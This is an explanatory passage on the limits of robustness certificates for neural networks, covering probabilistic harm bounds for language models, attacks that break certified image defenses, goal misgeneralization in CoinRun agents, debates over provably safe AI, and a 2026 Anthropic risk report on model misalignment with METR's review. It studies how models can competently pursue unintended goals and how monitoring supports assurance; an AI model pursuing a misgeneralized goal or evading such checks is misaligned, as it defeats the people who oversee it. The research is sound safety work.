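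### The probability of a harmful answer

Language models usually sample each token from a distribution they compute, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful, where the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. A checker again determines which answers count as harmful, and in three of the experiments it only looks for words from a short list.

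An upper bound comes from sampling. If all of $n$ sampled answers are harmless, then with 95% confidence the probability of a harmful one is at most

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If a model gives 12 answers and all are harmless, the upper bound on its probability of giving a harmful answer is 26%. With 95 harmless answers, the bound falls to 3.8%. Getting it below one in a million would take about 3.7 million answers, all harmless. Nazeri and colleagues allowed only about 1,000 generated tokens per setting, so their upper bounds lie between about 4% and 28%.

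The main contribution is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a program finds a harmful answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the total probability of harm is at least 0.001, whatever the rest of the tree contains. The program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If the search misses some, the bound is lower but still valid.

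The lower bounds for Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-4 ranged from zero to about one in a million. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100 graphics processor. A positive lower bound proves that a model can produce an answer that the checker rejects, but it cannot show that a model is safe. A low enough upper bound could show that, but the upper bounds are still far too high.

### Probabilities and guarantees for every input

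Even a very low upper bound on the probability of harm would be weaker than a guarantee for every input. Suppose a model receives 10,000 prompts equally often and gives a harmful answer to exactly one of them, every time. The probability of harm is 0.01%, but every user who types that prompt gets the harmful answer.

A bound on the probability of harm depends on the mix of prompts used in testing. If no prompt is more than $c$ times as common in use as it was in testing, the probability of harm in use is at most $c$ times the probability in testing. Suppose the probability in testing is 1 in 10,000, all of it due to one prompt. For a user who always types that prompt, $c$ is 10,000 and the limit rises to 100%. If a prompt that occurs in use never occurred in testing, no finite $c$ exists. The bounds of Nazeri and colleagues apply to a single prompt, so changing one word of it requires a new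 calculation.

Smoothing also works with probabilities, but its guarantee covers every altered image within the radius. This is possible because the system adds the noise itself, so the distribution of noisy copies is known around any image an attacker might choose, and the theorem limits how much the vote can differ between two nearby images. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to word vectors in the same way, but leave changes to the words themselves for future work. A certificate based on such noise would cover a ball around the word vectors, and that ball may contain no other sentence a user could type.

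## What a certificate leaves open about behaviour

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat" and a verifier certifies the answer at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Every image within that distance then gets the label "cat" too. The certificate leaves open whether the photograph shows a cat, and whether the network will be right about the next photograph. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
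|---|---|
| The answer is constant near this input | A proof, or a vote over noisy copies |
| The answer is correct | A label from someone who knows what the image shows |
| The answers will be right on new inputs | Accuracy on a random sample of such inputs |

Constant answers are easy to confuse with correct ones because the field uses both to define robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang include the correct label in their definition of local robustness, but their "maximal safe radius" is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer from the network, whether or not the original answer was correct.

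### Wrong answers with certificates

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust at every input and every radius. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show cats, so its accuracy and certified accuracy are both 10%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, no classifier can have a higher certified accuracy, because the regions around all the test images contain the same grey image, which can receive only one label.

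Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss a smoothed classifier that gives the same label 75% of the vote on every input. By the smoothing formula, every input gets a certified radius of 0.67σ, whether the label is right or wrong. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label, and they argue that researchers misdescribe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the network is wrong about the original input, it may be right about the nearest one with a different label. The two descriptions are equivalent for test images with known labels, but a deployed system receives images without labels, and an attacker may already have altered some of them. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from altered ones, and that the only dependable signal is a missing certificate. They worry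 that users who hear "guaranteed" will neglect other protections.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for changes to images that are large in ℓ2 distance but hard to notice, because they are smooth and barely affect the colour balance. They adjusted each image until the network gave the same wrong label to most of 400 noisy copies. The less restricted version of this attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer.

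Altered images do not always have smaller certified radii than natural ones, so the radius is not a reliable way to recognise them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered images had a mean radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet with the same σ, the altered images had the smaller mean radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels.

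The argument is correct about a single certificate on an unlabelled image, but it understates what that certificate rules out. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε, then the original lies inside the certified region, because distance is symmetric, and gets the same answer. The attack has therefore not changed the answer, although that answer may have been wrong before the attack. The images of Ghiasi and colleagues escape this constraint only because the alterations are larger than the certified radius.

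The objection also doesn't apply to certified accuracy, which counts only images that the network labels correctly. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at a radius of 8/255, measured on 10,000 test images. If new images come from the same source, the network will correctly label roughly 35% of them despite any attack within that radius, with a sampling error of about one percentage point.

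Certified accuracy does not measure how far a user can trust a certificate on an unlabelled image. The same network mislabels 42.81% of unaltered images. If a verifier could certify a quarter of those wrong answers, about 23% of all certificates would be for wrong answers.

### How much of the input space a certificate covers

A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so the possible images form a cube with 3,072 dimensions. A region with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a box with sides of 16/255, and its share of the cube is

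$$\left(\tfrac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3694}$$

Ten thousand such boxes would still fill only about $10^{-3690}$ of it.

Volume is the wrong measure here, so these numbers are less damning than they sound. Almost every point in the cube looks like static. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assign inputs that nobody can label to a "garbage class". No answer is right for these inputs, so a certificate there would be worthless. Measured by volume, a classifier that always answers "cat" gets a perfect score, and a network with certificates for 95% of realistic photographs scores no better than one with certificates for 35%.

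A better measure is the share of inputs in actual use that receive a certificate at a radius covering the changes of concern. That share depends on where the system operates, and researchers can estimate it from a test set only if the test images resemble the ones the system will receive.

### Changes outside the region

Many changes that a person would call small are large in ℓ∞ distance. Moving a one-pixel-wide white line sideways by one pixel on a black background changes some values from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the scale changes each value by about 25/255, three times the largest radius in common use.

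Current proofs cover camera movements far smaller than those a robot makes. For MetaRoom, the competition benchmark about camera movement, Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres for a shift and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. A robot moving at one metre per second covers the shift in ten microseconds. The rotation moves the line of sight by about four millimetres at a distance of a kilometre.

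The networks do not necessarily fail beyond these limits. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, then lets every pixel vary independently between those two values. The resulting box contains many images that no camera movement produces, and a larger movement would add many more.

Weather and lighting raise a different problem, because they change the images from which the certified regions start. De Palma cautions that a high certified accuracy generally guarantees nothing about other kinds of change, or about the same small changes to images that differ strongly from the training data. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the effect on smoothed classifiers. They used standard collections of test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and computed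 the average certified ℓ2 radius, counting wrong answers as zero. For classifiers trained with Gaussian noise, the results were:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blur and distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.301 | 0.155 |

Fog and similar changes cut the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. Networks trained to withstand attacks, but without certificates, stayed accurate on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the drop. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the Gaussian noise used in training. This noise contains as much fine grain as coarse variation, while natural photographs contain little fine grain. Training on it therefore mainly teaches a network to ignore fine grain, which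 does less to prepare it for fog, because fog changes large areas at once.

Retraining the classifiers on images with changes at every scale, with a penalty for inconsistent answers, raised the average certified radius on corrupted ImageNet images from 0.256 to 0.397. But the older method of training with Gaussian noise and a consistency penalty already reached 0.395, so the new training images added almost nothing there. They helped somewhat more on CIFAR-10.

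*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tested digit classifiers on 15 corruptions that none of them had seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training greatly raised or greatly lowered accuracy, depending on the corruption. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with added stripes, and both methods failed on changes in brightness. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the most accurate on corrupted images.

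Results for smoothing also vary with the training method. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that its method improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while an established method that trains on adversarial examples did not. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network will perform in fog or with a new camera, so engineers have to test those conditions separately.

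### Networks that are too stable

A network can also fail by ignoring changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, similar to those of common networks at the time.

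Those images could be any distance from the originals, so a robustness certificate would not normally cover them. The same failure can occur inside a certified region. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If the original pixels are all 0 or 1, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can affect the answer. But a person can easily see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, so grey strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, while the classifier erases them and gives the same answer as it did for the original 1.

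Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens to a published digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it by at most 0.4 per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

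People gave a different label to 37% of the program's images and 88% of the researcher's. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, as expected from its certificates, and so agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images. The proofs were correct, but the specification required the classifier to keep the original label even when the image showed a different digit. A box of this size fills at most $10^{-76}$ of the space of possible digit images and still contains recognisable pictures of other digits, which is another reason not to judge a certified region by its volume.

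Training for robustness seems to make this failure worse. At a radius of 0.3, the program changed how people labelled 21 images. An ordinary network gave the new label to a third of them, and a network trained on adversarial examples at that radius gave it to none. The exact figures mean little with so few images, but other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

For colour photographs, the usual radii are probably small enough to avoid the most obvious cases. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the largest standard radius, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. The problem still limits how far researchers can usefully increase the radius. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with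 such a measure could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Certificates for each new input

Defenders of certification can answer part of this criticism, because certificates are not restricted to a fixed test set. A smoothed classifier can compute a radius for every image it receives, and a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant can do so in a single forward pass. Each certified region is then around the image being classified, so it no longer matters that the regions around old test images cover almost none of the cube. A system could pass images without a certificate to a person or a slower backup.

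Such a system needs a backup that can handle many images. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 35.49%, between 22% and 65% of images would have no certificate, depending on how many wrong answers a verifier could certify. The competition also allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image for that network, which is far too slow for a moving car.

Some Lipschitz networks, as Cullen and colleagues describe, build this fallback into the classifier by withholding an answer whenever the leading label's margin is too small. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $K$ and the network answers only when the margin exceeds $K\varepsilon$, no two inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ can receive different answers, anywhere in the input space. This is a workable form of global robustness because a strip where the network gives no answer separates the classes. A network that labels every input "cat"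 also meets this requirement, so showing that the answers are right still requires labelled data.

Certificates can also cover rotations and other named changes. *TSS* (2020) adapts randomized smoothing to particular transformations and provided the first useful certificates against some of them on ImageNet, though it lowered ordinary accuracy. For brightness, the system brightens or darkens each copy of the whole image by a random amount with standard deviation σ, instead of adding separate noise to every pixel. The smoothing formula then applies to that one amount. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the vote, the answer is safe for any overall change in brightness up to 0.23, or about 59/255. (This ignores pixels that reach pure black or white.) The guarantee is much larger than for arbitrary changes because the attacker controls one number instead of 150,528.

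Rotation is harder because a computer must estimate new pixel values after each rotation, so two successive rotations do not produce exactly the same image as one larger rotation. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more complicated transformations and does about as well as *TSS* on several simple ones.

Verifiers without an error rate are making similar progress. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives linear bounds on pixel values directly from the camera's position and angle, using the geometry that relates two views of a flat surface. The runway classifier it tested was vulnerable to camera motion. Where no formula for the change exists, a generative network can learn the change from examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) verifies classifiers against changes learned this way and finds that robust training tends to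 raise certified robustness to them. These proofs cover only what the generative network can produce, as with the competition's image generators.

All these extensions require someone to specify the change in advance. A certificate for changes in brightness, for example, does not cover frost on a car's camera lens. Sun and colleagues studied corruptions that were absent from the classifiers' training data because they considered that case more realistic.

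## Why a robustness certificate does not reveal a network's goals

People who worry about advanced AI want to know what job a network has learned to do, as well as whether it keeps doing that job in bad conditions. A system's goal here means what its behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. A driver's single turn of the wheel, however steady, is consistent with almost any destination. But if she heads for the airport from several starting points and finds another route when a road is closed, her goal is probably to reach the airport.

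A local robustness certificate covers one situation and tiny variations of it. Two policies can therefore behave identically in every certified region and pursue different goals elsewhere. The same certificates hold for both policies, so they cannot show which of those goals a network has.

### A corridor with a coin

Suppose an agent stands at position $p$ in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10, and a coin lies at position $c$. One policy always moves right, while the other moves towards the coin. Written as networks that compute the score for "right" minus the score for "left", they are

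$$f_{\text{right}}(p, c) = 1 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{coin}}(p, c) = c - p$$

In training, the coin is always at 10 and the agent is at a whole-number position from 0 to 9, so both policies always move right. Both are locally robust at all ten training inputs with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. The difference $c - p$ is at least 1 at these inputs, and changing $c$ and $p$ by up to 0.4 each lowers it by at most 0.8.

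| Agent | Coin | Always right | Towards the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | right, certified | right, certified |
| 9 | 10 | right, certified | right, certified |
| 7 | 3 | right, certified | left, certified |

Only the last row distinguishes the two policies, and running each network once is enough to see the difference. The certificates in that row show that both answers are stable.

Many other policies fit the same training certificates. For example, $1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(9.6 - c)$ equals 1 throughout all ten certified regions, but it sends the agent left whenever the coin lies below 9.5. Any ReLU network has such a variant if its certified regions do not cover the whole input space. This shows only that the variants exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training produces a network with an unintended goal.

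### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

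Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of play. In 50,000 test levels with moved coins, their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A trivial policy that keeps moving right and sometimes jumps got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

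The coin may have had some influence, because the agents missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated they would if they could not see it. But another test supports the view that the agents had mainly learned to go right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agents went straight through it in all 114 cases where they reached it, whereas an agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there.

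Nobody certified these agents, but suppose a verifier had proved, for every frame of the training levels, that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 never alters the action. The proof would not show whether an agent was going right or seeking the coin, because both policies choose the same actions on those frames. A frame with the coin moved lies far outside the certified regions. A pixel that turns from pure yellow to pure blue changes by the full scale of 1 in all three colour values, more than 100 times the radius. Moving a yellow coin of 5 × 5 pixels across a blue background changes 150 values by 1, an ℓ2 distance of about 12, while the largest radius in the LipNeXt results was 1.

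When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere at test time. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that analysed unlabelled test levels and proposed two candidate rewards. After a person picked the right one, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. All three remedies supply information about levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and certificates around the original training frames contain no such information.

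### Robustness also protects bad behaviour

A certificate guarantees that an agent's action stays the same under small changes to its input, whether or not the action is desirable. If an agent walks past the coin in a certified frame, it also walks past it in every slightly altered version the certificate covers. The smoothing theorem for whole episodes likewise applies to any event, not just earning a reward. With the noise and attack budget from the earlier example, a smoothed agent that ignores the coin in 95% of episodes still ignores it in at least 74% under any permitted alteration of its observations.

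Robustness is useful in a system with the right goal, but it can make a wrong goal more dangerous because small disturbances won't stop the system from pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

### What a certificate does rule out

A certificate does give some information about a network's goals. It rules out every policy that changes its action within the certified region, such as one that turns left as soon as a single pixel gets slightly brighter. It also extends test results to nearby inputs. If an agent turns towards a moved coin in one frame, a certificate for that frame shows that the agent would make the same turn in every frame within the certified region.

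How much a certificate helps distinguish between two goals depends on how likely an agent with each goal would be to pass. If a coin-seeking agent and a right-going agent are equally likely to pass, the certificate does not change the odds between them. At small radii, their chances of passing are probably about equal.

At larger radii, a certificate can favor the unintended goal. In the corridor, the policy that always moves right is robust at every radius. The coin-seeking policy is not robust at radius 0.6 when the agent is at 9 and the coin at 10, because the agent could then be at 9.6 and the coin at 9.4. A certificate at that radius would therefore rule out the intended goal but not the unintended one.

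One can use this deliberately by choosing a region other than a small box, such as all inputs with the agent at 7 and the coin anywhere from 0 to 10. If a verifier proves that the action is "right" throughout that region, the policy ignores the coin when the agent is at 7, which is evidence about its goal. But proving that the action stays constant can only show that the policy is indifferent to something. Showing that it pursues the coin would require proving that its action changes correctly when the coin moves, and local robustness cannot express that.

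### Whether robust training changes the goal

A certificate might still be informative if training for robustness made networks learn better goals. Such training does affect which input features a network relies on. In a classification problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a robust classifier has to give up many weak features and depend on a single strong one. In the same paper, they found that the features learned by robust image classifiers more closely match what people notice in a picture.

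Robust training would help if the unintended goal depended on patterns too faint for people to see, but not in CoinRun, where the coin and the end wall are both plainly visible and a change of 2/255 hides neither. It gives an agent no reason to prefer one over the other. If it has any effect, it may favour going right, since a policy that ignores the coin has one fewer thing that a disturbance can affect. The digit classifiers that kept their answer while a 1 turned into a 4 failed in a similar way. No experiment described here settles the matter for agents, but the CoinRun results are a plausible guide, because changing where the coin appeared had a large effect and did not involve robustness to small perturbations.

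### Proofs that cover every situation

The objection that a certificate covers only tiny variations of one situation does not apply to proofs over a whole domain, such as those for the controllers with a handful of state variables. For the corridor, a suitable specification is easy to write:

$$c > p \;\Rightarrow\; f(p, c) > 0 \qquad\qquad c < p \;\Rightarrow\; f(p, c) < 0$$

A verifier would quickly refute this property for the policy that always moves right and prove it for the other policy. Here a proof does establish the goal, or at least the behaviour we would normally explain by that goal.

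The specification is wrong even for CoinRun, because an agent whose goal is the coin sometimes has to move away from it, for instance to avoid a monster. We want to prove that the agent gets the coin whenever it can, which is a statement about an entire episode of up to 1,000 steps. The verifier would need a model of the game and would have to follow the network's actions through it. It would also need a definition of a coin in terms of pixels. Connecting a program that draws the levels to the policy network could supply that definition, as in the competition benchmarks with image generators, but the proof would then cover only levels that the program can draw.

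Sometimes even the people who trained a system have not decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded finding something that was both yellow and a line, so it did not determine which property mattered. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the researchers wanted the agent to find lines regardless of color.

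They also tried to define mathematically when a policy has a goal at all. Their definition compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. According to one, the system is an agent that pursues some reward $R$ from a list. According to the other, it is a mere device that follows a fixed rule. If the agent explanation makes the recorded paths more probable on average, the system counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule indicates which goal it probably has:

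$$P(R \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid R)\, P(R)$$

One test of this definition used a small grid with one candidate goal for each accessible square. There, the definition distinguished a policy with the wrong goal from one that lacked skill. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved got a 99.99% probability of being an agent, while a policy that got stuck when its own starting point changed got 7%.

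The method worked because the list of candidate goals was short and complete. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list is hard to define in general and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. The system they trained on CoinRun has two networks, one that acts and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest near the end wall and hardly depended on the coin, but the acting network moved the agent through the wall and kept going. If even this small system does not have one clear goal, it is not obvious what to specify for a much larger one.

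No one has a formal specification of "acts in people's interests", or of much narrower goals that involve people. Without one, a verifier has no property to check, however fast it is and however much of the input space it covers.

### An argument that alignment cannot be certified

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that certifying alignment is mathematically impossible. Agarwal requires a procedure that never certifies a misaligned system (soundness), never rejects an aligned one (completeness), and runs in polynomial time (tractability). Two theorems are supposed to show that no procedure can meet all three requirements.

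According to one theorem, a sound and complete verification procedure cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, the theorem relies on the NP-hardness of verification, so it assumes P ≠ NP. It implies that no verifier can decide every linear specification for every network in polynomial time. It does not imply that every non-trivial property is hard, although the paper states this. For example, whether a network's output at the input zero is positive is a non-trivial property, since it varies between networks, but checking it takes a single run. Worst-case hardness also does not make any particular system hard to verify.

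For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem (1953). Under the theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. This result needs no assumption about P and NP, but it does not rule out proving a particular program correct, as people did for the seL4 kernel. Agarwal also notes that Rice's theorem does not cover deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only NP-hardness applies to them.

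The other theorem states that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, supposedly even if P = NP. The argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may behave identically on all of them. The paper's example is a classifier that takes inputs from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 for those above a single parameter θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so queries outside that interval cannot distinguish them.

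This step fails because the paper's definition gives the verifier the system itself, not just its outputs. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. That procedure is sound, complete and fast, so the example contradicts the theorem it is meant to illustrate. Even without access to θ, a verifier could tell these two classifiers apart by querying the input 0.05.

Nearly every non-statistical method in the verification literature uses the network's weights. Interval arithmetic, for example, uses them to bound the output for infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal demonstrates this on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Intervals certified a smaller square with 49% of the area, but failed at 64% and above. The looseness of interval bounds is a simpler explanation for this failure than the theorem, which Agarwal takes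 it to confirm. The boundaries of 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact solver could check them all and either prove the property or find a counterexample. If P were equal to NP, a verifier that uses the weights could do the same for larger networks in polynomial time.

The theorem is more convincing when applied to outsiders who can only send queries. If they know nothing else about a model, no finite number of good answers can prove to them that it behaves well on every input. Most people who use commercial AI models are in this position. Agarwal also sensibly recommends that any safety claim state the inputs it covers, its error rate and the specification it refers to, and this recommendation does not depend on the theorems.

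Both theorems assume a mathematically defined measure of alignment, and therefore that someone has already solved the problem of specifying a goal. They address only whether a computer could check the result. For now, the lack of such a measure is the more immediate obstacle.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that advanced AI should come with mathematical proofs of safety. They expect AI to find most of the proofs. People would not have to trust that AI, because a small program could check its proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification.

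Critics object that a proof applies only to a model of the world. An accurate model of everything a powerful AI might affect would have to include human bodies and minds, and someone would have to measure their current state. The proof also has to describe the machine that is running. The proof for the seL4 kernel, for example, does not cover a faulty chip in the computer that runs the kernel. These objections are strong for chatbots, because their effects depend on what people do with the answers.

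In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a similar point about the world model. He argues that using one only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate enough, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He adds that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verifiers, and that proofs about exact arithmetic do not carry over to the rounded arithmetic of real computers. As an example, he discusses a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that their product is harmless to humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

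Some proposals are more modest than this criticism suggests. Proving that a DNA machine will not make any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body, because it only concerns strings of letters. Such a proof would be useful, although it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Another reply is that one can verify a system's actions rather than its motives, for example by proving that a simple program between the AI and the outside world blocks every forbidden command.

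Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software tools could replace general AI agents, because the tools would often perform worse than machine learning and because someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. He still wants formal verification to remain one of several approaches.

The case for provable safety has become stronger in one respect since 2023. AI systems now find difficult proofs and write them in a form that computers can check, as they did when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a shortage of people who can write formal proofs is much less of an obstacle. But that hypothesis was already stated precisely. Progress in proving is not enough to determine what should be proved about an AI's goals, or whether a model of the world is accurate.

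### Proofs from a network's internal structure

Two networks that act differently when the coin moves must have different weights, even if they agree on every training frame. Understanding what the weights compute could therefore distinguish policies that certificates around those frames cannot. Mechanistic interpretability pursues this idea by trying to work out the algorithm a trained network uses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

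Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly. The order of the numbers hardly matters, because the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number with the most weight.

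There are only $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so one can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove nearly as much with much less computation. They knew that the order hardly matters and that the head works by comparison, so they could check only sequences with at most three different numbers and then bound the accuracy on all the others.

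| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the exhaustive one and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Unlike a local robustness certificate, it covers the network's average performance over all inputs. Shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is not perfectly accurate, and the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out always does the greatest possible damage. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues consider the accumulation of such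 errors the main obstacle to proofs for larger networks. In some of their proofs, treating a single component more crudely reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%.

At least two papers have since developed the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a way to compare explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound and a simpler one yields a shorter proof. This use does not require proofs to be feasible for large networks. The method is still far from providing guarantees for leading models, since Kimi K2 has about 120 million times as many parameters as these transformers. It also needs a formal specification, such as "the largest of four numbers", and the goal we would like a chatbot to have is not formally specified.

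The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to avoid adding up worst cases by giving up on proof. In ARC's paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu study heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the ten unexplained parts, such an argument would give an estimated total shift of around 0.3, which would be revised if someone showed that the parts tend to shift together. The estimate can be wrong, so it is not a certificate, but it could account for a network's whole structure in cases where a proof gives only a useless bound.

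An early experiment from ARC tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs in language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. One method fitted a simple statistical model to the network's internal values and extrapolated from it. It did better than plain random sampling but worse than sampling that favours inputs likely to produce the rare output. Heuristic estimates also need a formal description of the event whose probability they estimate, so they do not solve the problem of specifying a goal.

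### What assurance rested on in 2026

AI companies have had to judge the risk from their models without such proofs. In a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models probably cannot do serious harm unnoticed, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The report also relies on monitoring and other safeguards. These arguments are empirical, and none of them depends on a robustness certificate.

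In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

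Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

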